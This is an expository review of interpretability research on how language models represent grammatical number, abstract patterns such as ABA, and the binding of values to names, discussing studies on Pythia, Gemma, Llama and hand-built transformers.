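The table shows the effect of each model's strongest plural feature where tokens first become vectors. The first figure in each cell is for making a plural noun singular, and the second is for making a singular noun plural. An effect of 1 means that changing a single feature had the same effect as changing the noun.

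| What the verb follows | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase: "The man in the park" | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| A clause: "The man that the dog sees" | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Its own subject: "The man that the dog" | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Nearly all the features that mattered were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as many linguists think people do. In Pythia, one feature at the output favours singular verbs by default, and a plural noun changes the verb mostly by suppressing this feature. The evidence for a default is weaker in Llama, where, in all three kinds of sentence, adding the plural mark had a larger effect than removing it. The autoencoders' training also discourages negative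 strengths, which makes an absent feature harder to interpret.

Pythia has several ways to match a verb to a plural subject. If the verb comes right after the subject, no attention head has to move information between words. If other words intervene, attention can copy the information that the noun is plural straight to the last word before the verb, or first to the word after the noun, such as "that", and from there to the last word. In this indirect route, a plural noun suppresses a feature that holds back plural verbs, which makes a plural verb more likely.

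The indirect route causes errors. After a plural subject, Pythia activates a plural-verb feature on every word of the following clause, even where the next verb has a different subject. The fragment "The lawyers that the minister" needs a singular verb next, because the verb's subject is "minister", but the feature activated by "lawyers" makes a plural verb more likely. When the researchers removed this feature from the last word, the interference mostly went away. Plural nouns interfere more than singular ones, which would also fit GPT-2's mistakes in the cabinet test, since they all involved singular subjects.

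Strengthening a feature artificially can change the verb a model predicts, even if the model doesn't normally use that feature to choose the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs after phrases like "The man that the dog sees". But in the unaltered model, its strength depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, not "man", so it could not have been representing the number of the main verb's subject. Their final analysis therefore included only features that affected the verb and also differed between ordinary singular and plural sentences.

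Several findings don't fit a single rule that applies to any noun. Pythia has overlapping plural features for different kinds of nouns. One responds most strongly to words for people, such as "women" and "teachers", another mainly to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third to words related to art, religion and communication, such as "songs" and "saints". The two larger models each have one dominant feature for all three kinds of sentence, along with a few weaker ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of these divisions may come from the autoencoders, which can split one feature into several.

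Pythia is similarly uneven with verbs. "Go" and "goes" are separate tokens with unrelated numbers, so it has to learn the pair rather than form one from the other by adding letters. It chooses the correct form more reliably for verbs that are likely in the context. After "The dogs that the cat sees", it gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Such mistakes almost never appear in the text it generates, because both forms are so unlikely there. However, the main plural-verb feature also favours the French "sont", the Portuguese "são" and the Italian "hanno", so it is not just a list of English words.

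The researchers could not identify how the model finds the subject. An attention head has to match the last word with the right noun before it can copy the plural mark, and they expected to find a "subject" feature in the queries and keys. In one important head, they removed features from the query one at a time, and 11.04 per cent of these removals weakened the link between the two words by more than half. Removing random directions did the same in 11.62 per cent of cases, so the features did not explain how the head makes the match.

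Earlier work had also identified circuits, parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. Millière and Buckner cite a circuit for agreement identified by Marks and colleagues, whose sentences Solinsky and Pakhomov reused, and one for filler-gap sentences identified by Boguraev and colleagues. In "What did Kyle buy?", the word "what" fills the place after "buy" where a statement would have an object. To handle such sentences, a network has to carry forward the information that an object is missing, much as it carries the plural from "keys", and the distance can be just as long.

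The evidence is concentrated on a few models and on English. Boleda and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that BERT accounted for 30 per cent of the results and that 69 per cent of the articles covered only English. Boleda has also argued, in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2026), that models encode grammar in a more symbol-like way than word meaning.

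### Asking the model for a verdict

Some linguists test models the way they test people, by asking whether a sentence is grammatical, and the results have often been poor. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. They used 80 sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena, half of them ungrammatical, and asked each model about every sentence ten times, for a total of 2,400 judgments.

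When asked whether sentences were grammatical, the models were right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions. One version of GPT-3 answered "yes" 89 per cent of the time, so it accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also changed from one repetition to the next. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were more consistent and much better at spotting errors.

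The models recognised ungrammatical sentences more often than chance only when the sentences tested agreement with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Dentella and colleagues attribute this to agreement being easier to capture from which words occur together. That explanation works for many sentences, since "dogs" often appears with "bark", but it can't explain the results from Ahuja and colleagues' models, whose training text never showed that a verb might not agree with the nearest noun.

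In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also three of the five grammatical ones, the opposite of the earlier bias. Some of these sentences are hard for people too. For example, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" is grammatical but makes sense only if Saul is a prize. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, and they describe their samples as small.

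Murphy and colleagues also tested agreement. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, o3-mini-high produced "The pair of scholars debate their thesis in a hurried conference", with the explanation that "pair" is singular and requires "debates". Murphy and colleagues count the sentence as good English, as most speakers probably would. The explanation seems to repeat a schoolbook rule that is stricter than actual usage.

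In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies that such tests measure the wrong thing. His five-year-old speaks very well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He also cites a 2024 study he co-wrote with Hu and others, in which GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the standard rules. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, could not give explicit judgments, but the probabilities they assigned distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

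In Lupyan's preliminary tests, the model seemed to become able to separate grammar from meaning explicitly after a little further training on instructions and answers, none of which were about grammaticality. If so, the model contained the relevant information before it could report it. In another informal test, GPT-5 was as good as adults at writing grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins".

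The reply is convincing about the early models, whose failures show mainly that they couldn't reliably turn what affected their predictions into a "yes" or "no". Judgments still matter, because people can use their knowledge of grammar to detect errors, and a model that can't has a narrower ability. But neither result settles whether a network stores a rule. A calculator adds by stored rules but can't state them, and a chatbot can recite a textbook's agreement rule whether or not that rule affects how it chooses verbs.

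### Is the number direction a stored rule?

Reversing one direction in a network's activations can change the verb form for many different nouns. That direction represents whether the subject is plural, which is an input to an agreement rule rather than the rule itself. The rule would have to be in the weights that take this value from the subject and use it to select a verb.

To test whether those weights store a rule, a researcher could try to edit them so that verbs agree with the nearest noun, or take the opposite number from their subject. If the weights do store a rule, the new pattern should appear with both rare and common nouns, and over both long and short distances. Ahuja and colleagues came closest to this when they removed heads and obtained a network that followed the linear rule. However, their models were tiny, and removing parts until the behaviour changes is much less precise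 than rewriting a stored rule.

The plural mark resembles a symbol in that its strengths on singular and plural nouns hardly overlap, and attention can copy it from one position to another. But in Pythia it is spread over several features that depend on the kind of noun, and changing the strongest feature usually accounts for only part of the difference between singular and plural. The mark is therefore only roughly discrete. Pythia also has trouble with improbable verbs, which counts against the mark on the familiarity test, although larger models may do better.

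### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge of a rule as a middle case between storing the rule explicitly and merely behaving as if one did. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if all the judgments that the rule groups together have a single internal cause, even if the system contains no explicit statement of the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have this kind of knowledge.

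Two programs could choose verbs correctly for the same thousand nouns in different ways. One has a separate entry for every noun form, linking "key" to "is" and "keys" to "are". The other gives every plural noun the same mark, which leads to "are". Their answers on those nouns would be identical, but damaging one entry in the first program affects one noun, while damaging the mark in the second affects all the plurals. Only the second has tacit knowledge of agreement. Chomsky had credited speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammar, and the philosopher W. V. Quine objected by asking how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. Researchers can sometimes tell by intervening on part of a system and observing which outputs change.

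Davies set three conditions:

- the inputs and outputs have meanings, so that an observer can see which cases belong together;
- one internal cause handles all the cases that belong together;
- the inputs in each group share some physical property that brings this cause into play.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations failed the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases need not share any property that could trigger the same process. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models represent inputs with related meanings as nearby vectors, which can go through the same process without sharing an identical part.

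Budding's main evidence concerns facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in GPT-J by editing weights in its middle layers. One edit, for example, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to reworded questions and mostly left other facts unchanged, as expected if all the model's answers about the tower had one internal cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts, and Hase and colleagues later found that editing other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

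Budding's paper uses agreement only as an illustration, but her argument fits the number experiments fairly well. In Llama, one plural feature affected the verb in all three kinds of sentence, which makes it a plausible common cause. The evidence from Pythia is less clear, because it has different plural features for different nouns and different routes for different distances, so each cause may be common only to a group of sentences.

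Tacit knowledge meets part of the second test for an explicit rule, because changing the common cause changes behaviour across the cases it covers. Tacit knowledge doesn't require the system to consult an instruction, and Budding accepts that networks don't look rules up as a database program does. But she adds that if researchers could find and describe an agreement rule encoded in a network, the rule would be explicit in principle, even if finding it took special tools.

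Davies's third condition, in its original form, is close to the test of discreteness because it requires the same property to recur in every relevant input. Budding's weaker version drops this requirement. A shared cause could also help a network pass the slot test if the vector for an invented noun such as "blicks" is close to those of other plurals, but the definition neither guarantees this nor requires success with unfamiliar words. A plural mark could be weaker on rarer nouns and still be the one cause behind all the verbs that agree with them.

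## How networks learn abstract patterns such as ABA

In the agreement experiments, a network could treat the nouns "women", "lamps" and "saints" differently and still get most verbs right, but a pattern of arbitrary items has to apply to all of them in the same way. In the pattern ABA, the third item repeats the first, as in "ga ti ga", and in ABB it repeats the second, as in "ga ti ti". Someone who has learned ABA can complete "wo fe" with "wo" without having heard either syllable before, because the pattern depends only on which syllables are the same.

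### An experiment with infants

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used these patterns to test whether infants can learn abstract rules. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to triples of syllables that all followed one pattern. They then heard triples of new syllables, some with the same pattern and some with the other. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the triples that broke the pattern, by an average of 40 per cent. The infants might have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA doesn't, so a later experiment compared ABB with AAB, which also contains one. All 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

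Marcus also argued that the simple recurrent networks of the time could not represent variables, and so could not extend a pattern to items outside their training data. Several groups replied with networks that reproduced the infants' results.

It is now doubtful that infants can do this. Visser and colleagues repeated the experiment in 30 laboratories with 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months, who listened about equally long to both kinds of triple. The data favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of about 30. Visser and colleagues used new syllables, but they point out that *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) found no effect with Marcus's original ones either. The task is still a good test for networks, because the right answer depends only on a relation between the items.

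### From tokens to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models the task as text. A typical prompt contains two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and a third that breaks off after "ks ixe", which the model should complete with "ks". The prompts have separator marks between the tokens. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B got 95 per cent of these prompts right.

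Transformers often continue repeated text with induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Induction heads don't help here, because neither "ks" nor "ixe" has occurred before. Yang and colleagues propose that three other kinds of attention head, acting one after another, complete the pattern.

*Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the last item of each complete example. At the second "ptest", such a head's query matches the key of the first "ptest". The value it retrieves mainly contains the matching token's position within the example, rather than the token itself. The vector at the second "ptest" now roughly encodes "same as the first item", which Yang and colleagues call the variable A. In "ptest yi yi", the same head would produce B, "same as the second item".

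*Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where they attend to the third item of each earlier example and copy its role. The vector at that position then predicts an A, but not yet a particular token.

*Retrieval heads*, in the late layers, use the predicted role as a query. In the unfinished example, "ks" is the A and "ixe" is the B, so these heads attend to "ks" and copy the token itself to the output.

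Programmers call this indirection. The machine first computes a location, then fetches whatever is stored there. A spreadsheet formula that refers to a cell works the same way, so it doesn't need changing when someone types a new number into the cell.

### Changing the role but not the answer

To check that some heads really pass on roles instead of tokens, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as these:

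| Pattern | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same answer, and their examples end in the same tokens. The researchers copied the output of one head from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head passes on a token, the answer should stay the same. If it passes on a role, the model should now repeat the second item of "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. They measured the change by

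$$s=(z_{\text{ixe}}-z_{\text{ks}})_{\text{after}}-(z_{\text{ixe}}-z_{\text{ks}})_{\text{before}},$$

where $z$ is a token's score before the softmax. A value of 1 means that the odds of "ixe" against "ks" have become 2.7 times as high.

The heads that had this effect were in the early layers when the researchers changed the last item of each example, and in the middle layers when they changed the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, they used pairs that had the same pattern but swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example. The heads that changed the answer were in later layers. The attention patterns also agreed with the proposal. However, the strongest single heads in Llama 3.1 70B reached only about 0.5 in the first stage and about 1 in the other two, so several heads carry out each step together.

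The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring heads of one kind. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had the same effect only when nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads were off. This is strong evidence that the model needs all three kinds of head for the task.

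Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. Those from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had all three kinds of head and were nearly perfect after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

### An instruction made of numbers

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and asked what the examples in the prompt contribute. Gemma completes 17 per cent of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Mostly the same attention heads matter in both cases, but the effect of a single head can be eight times as large after ten examples.

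Wessel then gave Gemma two tokens with no examples to suggest a pattern, and Gemma repeated the first token only 1 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 56 per cent when Wessel copied in the outputs that 16 of Gemma's 208 heads had produced on a prompt with ten ABA examples and the same two tokens at the end. With outputs from an ABB prompt, Gemma repeated the second token 73 per cent of the time. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs, which might have contained the answer itself, had a much smaller effect, with Gemma completing the ABA pattern 18 per cent of the time.

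In another experiment, Wessel averaged the outputs of the relevant heads over many ABA prompts and added the resulting vector at the last token of new two-token prompts. Gemma then repeated the first token 86 per cent of the time. An average over many prompts can't contain the answer to a new one, so the vector works like an instruction to repeat the first item. The retrieval heads seem to carry out this instruction, because the rate fell to 13 per cent when they were switched off.

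This vector is more like a rule than the plural mark is, because it selects the operation, and replacing it with the ABB vector changes the answer for many different tokens. It is a temporary instruction that the network works out from the prompt and holds in its activity, like a program in a computer's memory. However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so it was far stronger than usual. The experiment also didn't change the weights that carry out the instruction, except by switching heads off, so it doesn't show whether anyone could edit them to carry out a different one.

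### Training on more tokens and more rules

Pretrained models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell why they developed these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the task alone. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and the network had to predict the sixth token. Most of the networks used the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2, and they developed symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 therefore probably failed in the earlier study because of its training, not its design or size.

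Li and Webb wanted to know whether a network represents a role in the same way whatever token fills it. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gave a vector $e_A$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, which gave $e_B$. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector $h$ at the third token in every layer:

$$h_{\text{swapped}}=h-e_A+e_B .$$

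For an ABB prompt they did the reverse. If the prompt is "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok21", the right answer is "tok21", and the swap should change the network's answer to "tok7". The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. If $h$ is the sum of a token part and a role part, and the role part is the same for every token, the swap will work on any prompt. If the network has learned something different about each token, an average difference will fit few tokens, and the flip rate will be low.

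| What the researchers varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| 2 rules, 100 tokens | 5% |
| 10 rules, 100 tokens | 95% |
| No tokens restricted to one role | 98% |
| All tokens restricted to one role | near 0% |

Vocabulary size may matter because it determines how often each example recurs in training. With 50 tokens, there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete examples, and the two million training prompts contain each of them about 400 times, so a network could learn them one by one. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million, and most never occur in training, so comparing the tokens is much easier than memorising examples. Networks trained on too few prompts also had a flip rate near zero, but they had only memorised their prompts and failed on new ones. The networks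 with 100 tokens, however, answered new prompts correctly and still had a flip rate of 5 per cent.

The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret. The two-rule networks were trained on ABA and ABB, but the ten-rule networks were trained on five-item patterns such as ABABA and ABCBB. The second group therefore had longer examples as well as more rules, and either change could have raised the flip rate.

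In the last experiment in the table, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to one role during training, so that each occurred only as an A or only as a B. When they restricted every token, a network could recognise the rule from the third token alone, without comparing tokens. The networks had nearly perfect accuracy on prompts like those in training. Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the two groups of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100, the networks failed, as expected if they had learned the role of each token. With larger vocabularies they succeeded, even when every token had been restricted to one role in training. So networks do not always learn an available shortcut, perhaps because learning the roles of thousands of tokens takes longer than learning to compare two tokens.

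In the experiments on vocabulary and rules, Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply even with vocabularies of 50 and 100. Variety in the data therefore affects how soon a network represents roles uniformly, and a low flip rate may be temporary. The size of the network also matters. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a two-layer network took longer to learn the task than a 12-layer one, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. The 12-layer network began with a flip rate of zero, probably because it had room for a less general solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete new sequences with it.

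### The same behaviour from different machinery

Li and Webb's networks inferred the rule with symbol abstraction heads but did not apply it with symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Both tokens of the unfinished example were already present in the vector at the last position, in separate sets of directions, called subspaces, one for each role. The network then seemed to rotate these subspaces according to the rule. In a simplified version, the first token is a number $a$ along one direction, the second is a number $b$ along another, and the output depends only on the second direction. For ABB, the network can leave the vector alone, and the output is $b$. For ABA, it makes a quarter turn,

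$$(a,\,b)\to(-b,\,a),$$

and the output is $a$.

The evidence for the rotation comes from following vectors through the layers and from probes. Li and Webb trained probes on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In the first five layers, the probes identified which token had which role, and from the eighth layer on they identified which token was the right answer. This fits a gradual rotation, but Li and Webb did not interfere with the rotation itself, so the rotation is less certain than the role of the symbol abstraction heads.

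If the account is right, a network can pass every behavioural test of ABA without following a pointer to another position. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a network has the three-stage mechanism of the pretrained models. This difference also limits what we can learn about large networks from small ones. Li and Webb suspect that the later heads develop only with a greater variety of rules, but they have not tested this.

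They also changed the transformer itself. The flip rate was 100 per cent when its small networks used separate weights for each position, 100 per cent when the same vector served as query, key and value, and about 90 per cent when a small learned network compared tokens instead of multiplying queries by keys. Finally, they removed attention altogether. This network joined all the token vectors into one long list and passed it through four blocks of ordinary units. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs.

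Marcus had argued that networks without built-in variables could not learn such patterns. A network without attention has no built-in way to compare or copy tokens, so its success is good evidence that training can produce these abilities. Li and Webb's test differed from the one Marcus gave infants, however. His final triples contained new syllables, while theirs were new combinations of tokens that had each occurred hundreds of times in training.

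The flip rate is also a weaker measure for the network without attention. In a transformer, the researchers changed the vector at one token. The network without attention has no separate vector for each token, so they added the difference to its entire internal state. The swap requires only one signal, the same for every token, that determines whether the network outputs the first or the second item. How the network produces and uses that signal is unknown.

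### How independent roles are of tokens

Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of heads across prompts that shared either roles or tokens. For symbol abstraction heads, the similarities had a correlation of 0.56 with the pattern expected if only roles mattered, and 0.24 with the pattern expected if only tokens did. For symbolic induction heads, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.03. The outputs therefore mostly reflect roles, but at least in the early heads they also carry some information about the tokens. A probe trained on one set of tokens could tell ABA from ABB with more than 98 per cent accuracy on a completely different set. This shows that part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens, though later layers may still use the rest.

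Wessel tested this more directly by copying the outputs of symbolic induction heads into one-example prompts. The outputs came either from prompts that shared tokens with the one-example prompts or from prompts with entirely different tokens. In Llama, accuracy on ABA was 83 per cent in both cases. In Gemma, the improvement with different tokens was only 69 per cent as large as with shared tokens, and in Qwen it was 52 per cent as large. Llama's roles are thus close to what a symbol machine would have, while those in Gemma and Qwen are partly tied to particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that such traces of particular tokens might help explain why models, like people, often reason better about some subjects than others, but they have not tested this.

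### Beyond patterns of three items

Another limitation of the task is that a role may be nothing more than a position, since the A is always the first item in an unfinished example and the B is always the second. In Yang and colleagues' own account, the symbol abstraction heads pass on positions. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying operation. A harder test, which a pointer to a fixed position would fail, would ask for the item that occurred twice, wherever it occurred, so that "wo wo fe", "wo fe wo" and "fe wo wo" would all continue with "wo".

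Li and Webb found a similar effect of vocabulary size when networks had to match names with attributes. Yang and colleagues tested pretrained models on two other kinds of problem. In letter-string analogies, "i j k" becomes "i j l", "b c d" becomes "b c e", and the model has to do the same to "w x y". In verbal analogies, "rich" goes with "poor" and "fearful" with "brave", so "energetic" should go with "idle". Using the same kind of intervention, they again found three stages.

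The model used many of the same heads for the letter strings as for ABA and ABB, but mostly different heads for the verbal analogies. The name "retrieval head" also fits the verbal-analogy heads less well, because "idle" appears nowhere in the prompt and the model has to draw on what it learned in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in these models depends on symbolic mechanisms. Their evidence is strong for the copying task, but a single mechanism that applied any rule to any content should have used largely the same heads for letter strings and verbal analogies.

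## How networks attach values to names

In an ABA pattern, a syllable's position is enough to determine its role. But after reading "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand", a model has to answer "Thailand" when asked where Bob lives, although nothing in its training connects this Bob with either country. To do this, it has to keep track of which value belongs to which name. This is called binding, and symbol manipulation is of little use without it. For example, a machine that applies the rule "the loser pays the winner" has to register which player lost as well as the two players' names.

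Ordinary computers attach values to names using addressed memory, a long row of numbered cells. When a program contains the line "x = 7", the computer reserves a cell for x, say number 5012, and writes 7 in it. When a later instruction mentions x, the computer reads the value in cell 5012. As Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) point out in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, this separates the machinery from the values, so the same instructions work for any value. A cell can also hold the number of another cell, which lets a program follow a chain of cells. Writing a new value replaces the old one. Cell 5012 is no harder to read when a million other cells are in use.

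### Binding by multiplication

A network has to bind values to names using vectors. Suppose the vector for Jerry is (1, 2) and the vector for Paul is (3, 1). Adding them doesn't record who loves whom, because the sum is (4, 3) for both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Smolensky published a method that keeps the two sentences distinct by multiplying each name's vector by a vector for its role before adding. This operation, called the tensor product, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

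Let the vector for the lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for the loved be (0.8, −0.6). "Jerry loves Paul" then becomes

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Jerry}\,\otimes\,\text{lover}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2.4&-1.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Paul}\,\otimes\,\text{loved}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

while "Paul loves Jerry" gives a different grid, with 2.6 and 1.8 in the top row and 2.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row. To find out who does the loving in the first sentence, the network multiplies each row of its grid by the lover vector:

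$$3\times0.6+(-1)\times0.8=1,\qquad 2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.$$

The result is (1, 2), which is Jerry. Paul contributes nothing to it because the two role vectors are at right angles, so 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) explains that retrieval is exact whenever every pair of role vectors is at right angles. The representation is distributed, since each of the four numbers in the grid mixes Jerry with Paul, but it still returns each name exactly, as a memory cell would.

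If the roles overlap, retrieval returns a mixture. Suppose the loved vector is (1, 0) instead. Multiplying it by the lover vector gives 0.6 rather than 0, and a request for the lover now produces

$$\text{Jerry}+0.6\times\text{Paul}=(2.8,\;2.6).$$

This is closer to Paul's vector than to Jerry's, so a program that picked the nearest name would get the sentence backwards. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) describes how to avoid this by retrieving with a specially computed vector instead of the role vector itself. Here, (0, 1.25) recovers Jerry's vector exactly. But the method works only if no role vector is a combination of the others, which limits vectors of two numbers to two roles. If the sentence also mentions a witness, some mixing is unavoidable.

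Longer vectors have room for more roles, but they make the grid much larger. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, attaching one role to a name takes a million numbers, and attaching two roles at once takes a billion. Other binding methods are more compact. According to *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023), any binding method that respects addition can be derived from the tensor product, so the compact methods are in effect compressed versions of the grid.

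### A symbol machine made of attention

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues built a complete symbol-processing system inside a type of transformer. Its main task is to rearrange phrases after seeing one example. If the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", the system should turn "F G V J K L" into "J K L V F G". The letters are arbitrary, and the phrases on either side of the V can differ in length.

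They wrote the solution as a production system, an old kind of AI program in which if-then rules share a workspace. The workspace has a record for each symbol, with entries for its position, its part of the prompt, and its phrase. About thirty rules are enough. Some work out the structure, for example by treating a symbol that occurs in both the example and the new question as a fixed separator. Others write the answer. One of these, slightly simplified, applies if the symbol just written occurs in the new question and the symbol after it there belongs to the same phrase. The rule then writes that next symbol, so it writes K after J and L after K. L ends its phrase, so other rules apply next. In the example's answer, a separator follows the corresponding phrase, so these rules write V.

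Each rule becomes one layer of the network. The "if" part goes into the queries and keys. A position's query lists the entries it needs, and attention goes to a position whose key has all of them. The "then" part goes into the value, which holds the entries to write. Each kind of entry has its own stretch of the vector, which amounts to a tensor product with very simple role vectors. A new entry counts twice as much as the old one, and a cleaning step then keeps only the largest number in each stretch, so the new entry completely replaces the old one. A compiler produces all the weights from the rules, without training.

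The hand-built network correctly answered the first 1,000 questions in each of four test sets, including one with seven phrases and one with unfamiliar symbols. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the same task. Two small GPT-style transformers correctly answered more than 99 per cent of familiar questions, but less than 1 per cent of those with symbols they had seen only in one-symbol copying exercises. They had learned something tied to particular symbols, whereas the hand-built network has real slots, although it doesn't allow a symbol to occur twice in the same question. Of twelve pretrained models that the researchers tested in autumn 2024, GPT-4 did best, with 75 per cent.

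Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their rule language can express any computation a computer can perform, because five rules can imitate any instruction of a Turing machine. They stress that the work concerns "computability, and not learnability". It refutes the claim that networks of this general kind could never bind variables or apply explicit rules. Anyone can change one of the if-then rules, recompile the weights and get the changed behaviour, so this network stores rules in the full sense. But this does not show what training produces. The network also differs from a standard transformer. Its attention selects exactly one position, whereas standard attention blends information from several. It also has a cleaning step that removes every small error, and some of its layers repeat until nothing changes, whereas a standard transformer goes through its layers once per token.

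### Labels that pair names with values

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for binding in trained models, mainly LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. Each of their texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one label and Bob and Thailand another, and answers by finding the country whose label matches the name in the question. They call the labels binding IDs. If the model attaches a label by simple addition, the vector at a country is

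$$\Gamma(\text{country},k)=f(\text{country})+b(k),$$

where $f$ depends only on which country it is and $b(k)$ only on whether it belongs to the first pair or the second. The same holds for names, with their own version of each label.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts to find the difference between the second label and the first. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the two labels and leave the countries alone. The table gives the model's accuracy, corrected for its general preference for some answers:

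| Labels swapped | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the labels on only the countries or only the names made the model give the wrong country nearly every time. Swapping both restored the right answers, because Alice and France again had the same label. Replacing the differences with random vectors had almost no effect. The answers also hardly changed when the researchers altered the position information of the names or the countries, so the labels were not simply token positions.

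Plain addition works here, although it failed for Jerry and Paul, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Alice and France never have to share a vector with Bob and Thailand, so the model does not need a grid to keep the pairs apart. Each position needs only enough of a label for the model to match each name with its country later.

Feng and Steinhardt found that the labels form a continuous space rather than a discrete set. A blend of two labels also works as a label, and the model tends to confuse pairs whose labels are close together. All sufficiently large models in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such labels, and labels from one task worked in others, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to longer texts that give several facts about each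 person or thing. One direction in the model's activity mainly indicates the person or thing and another the kind of fact, so each fact has its own place, like a cell in a table.

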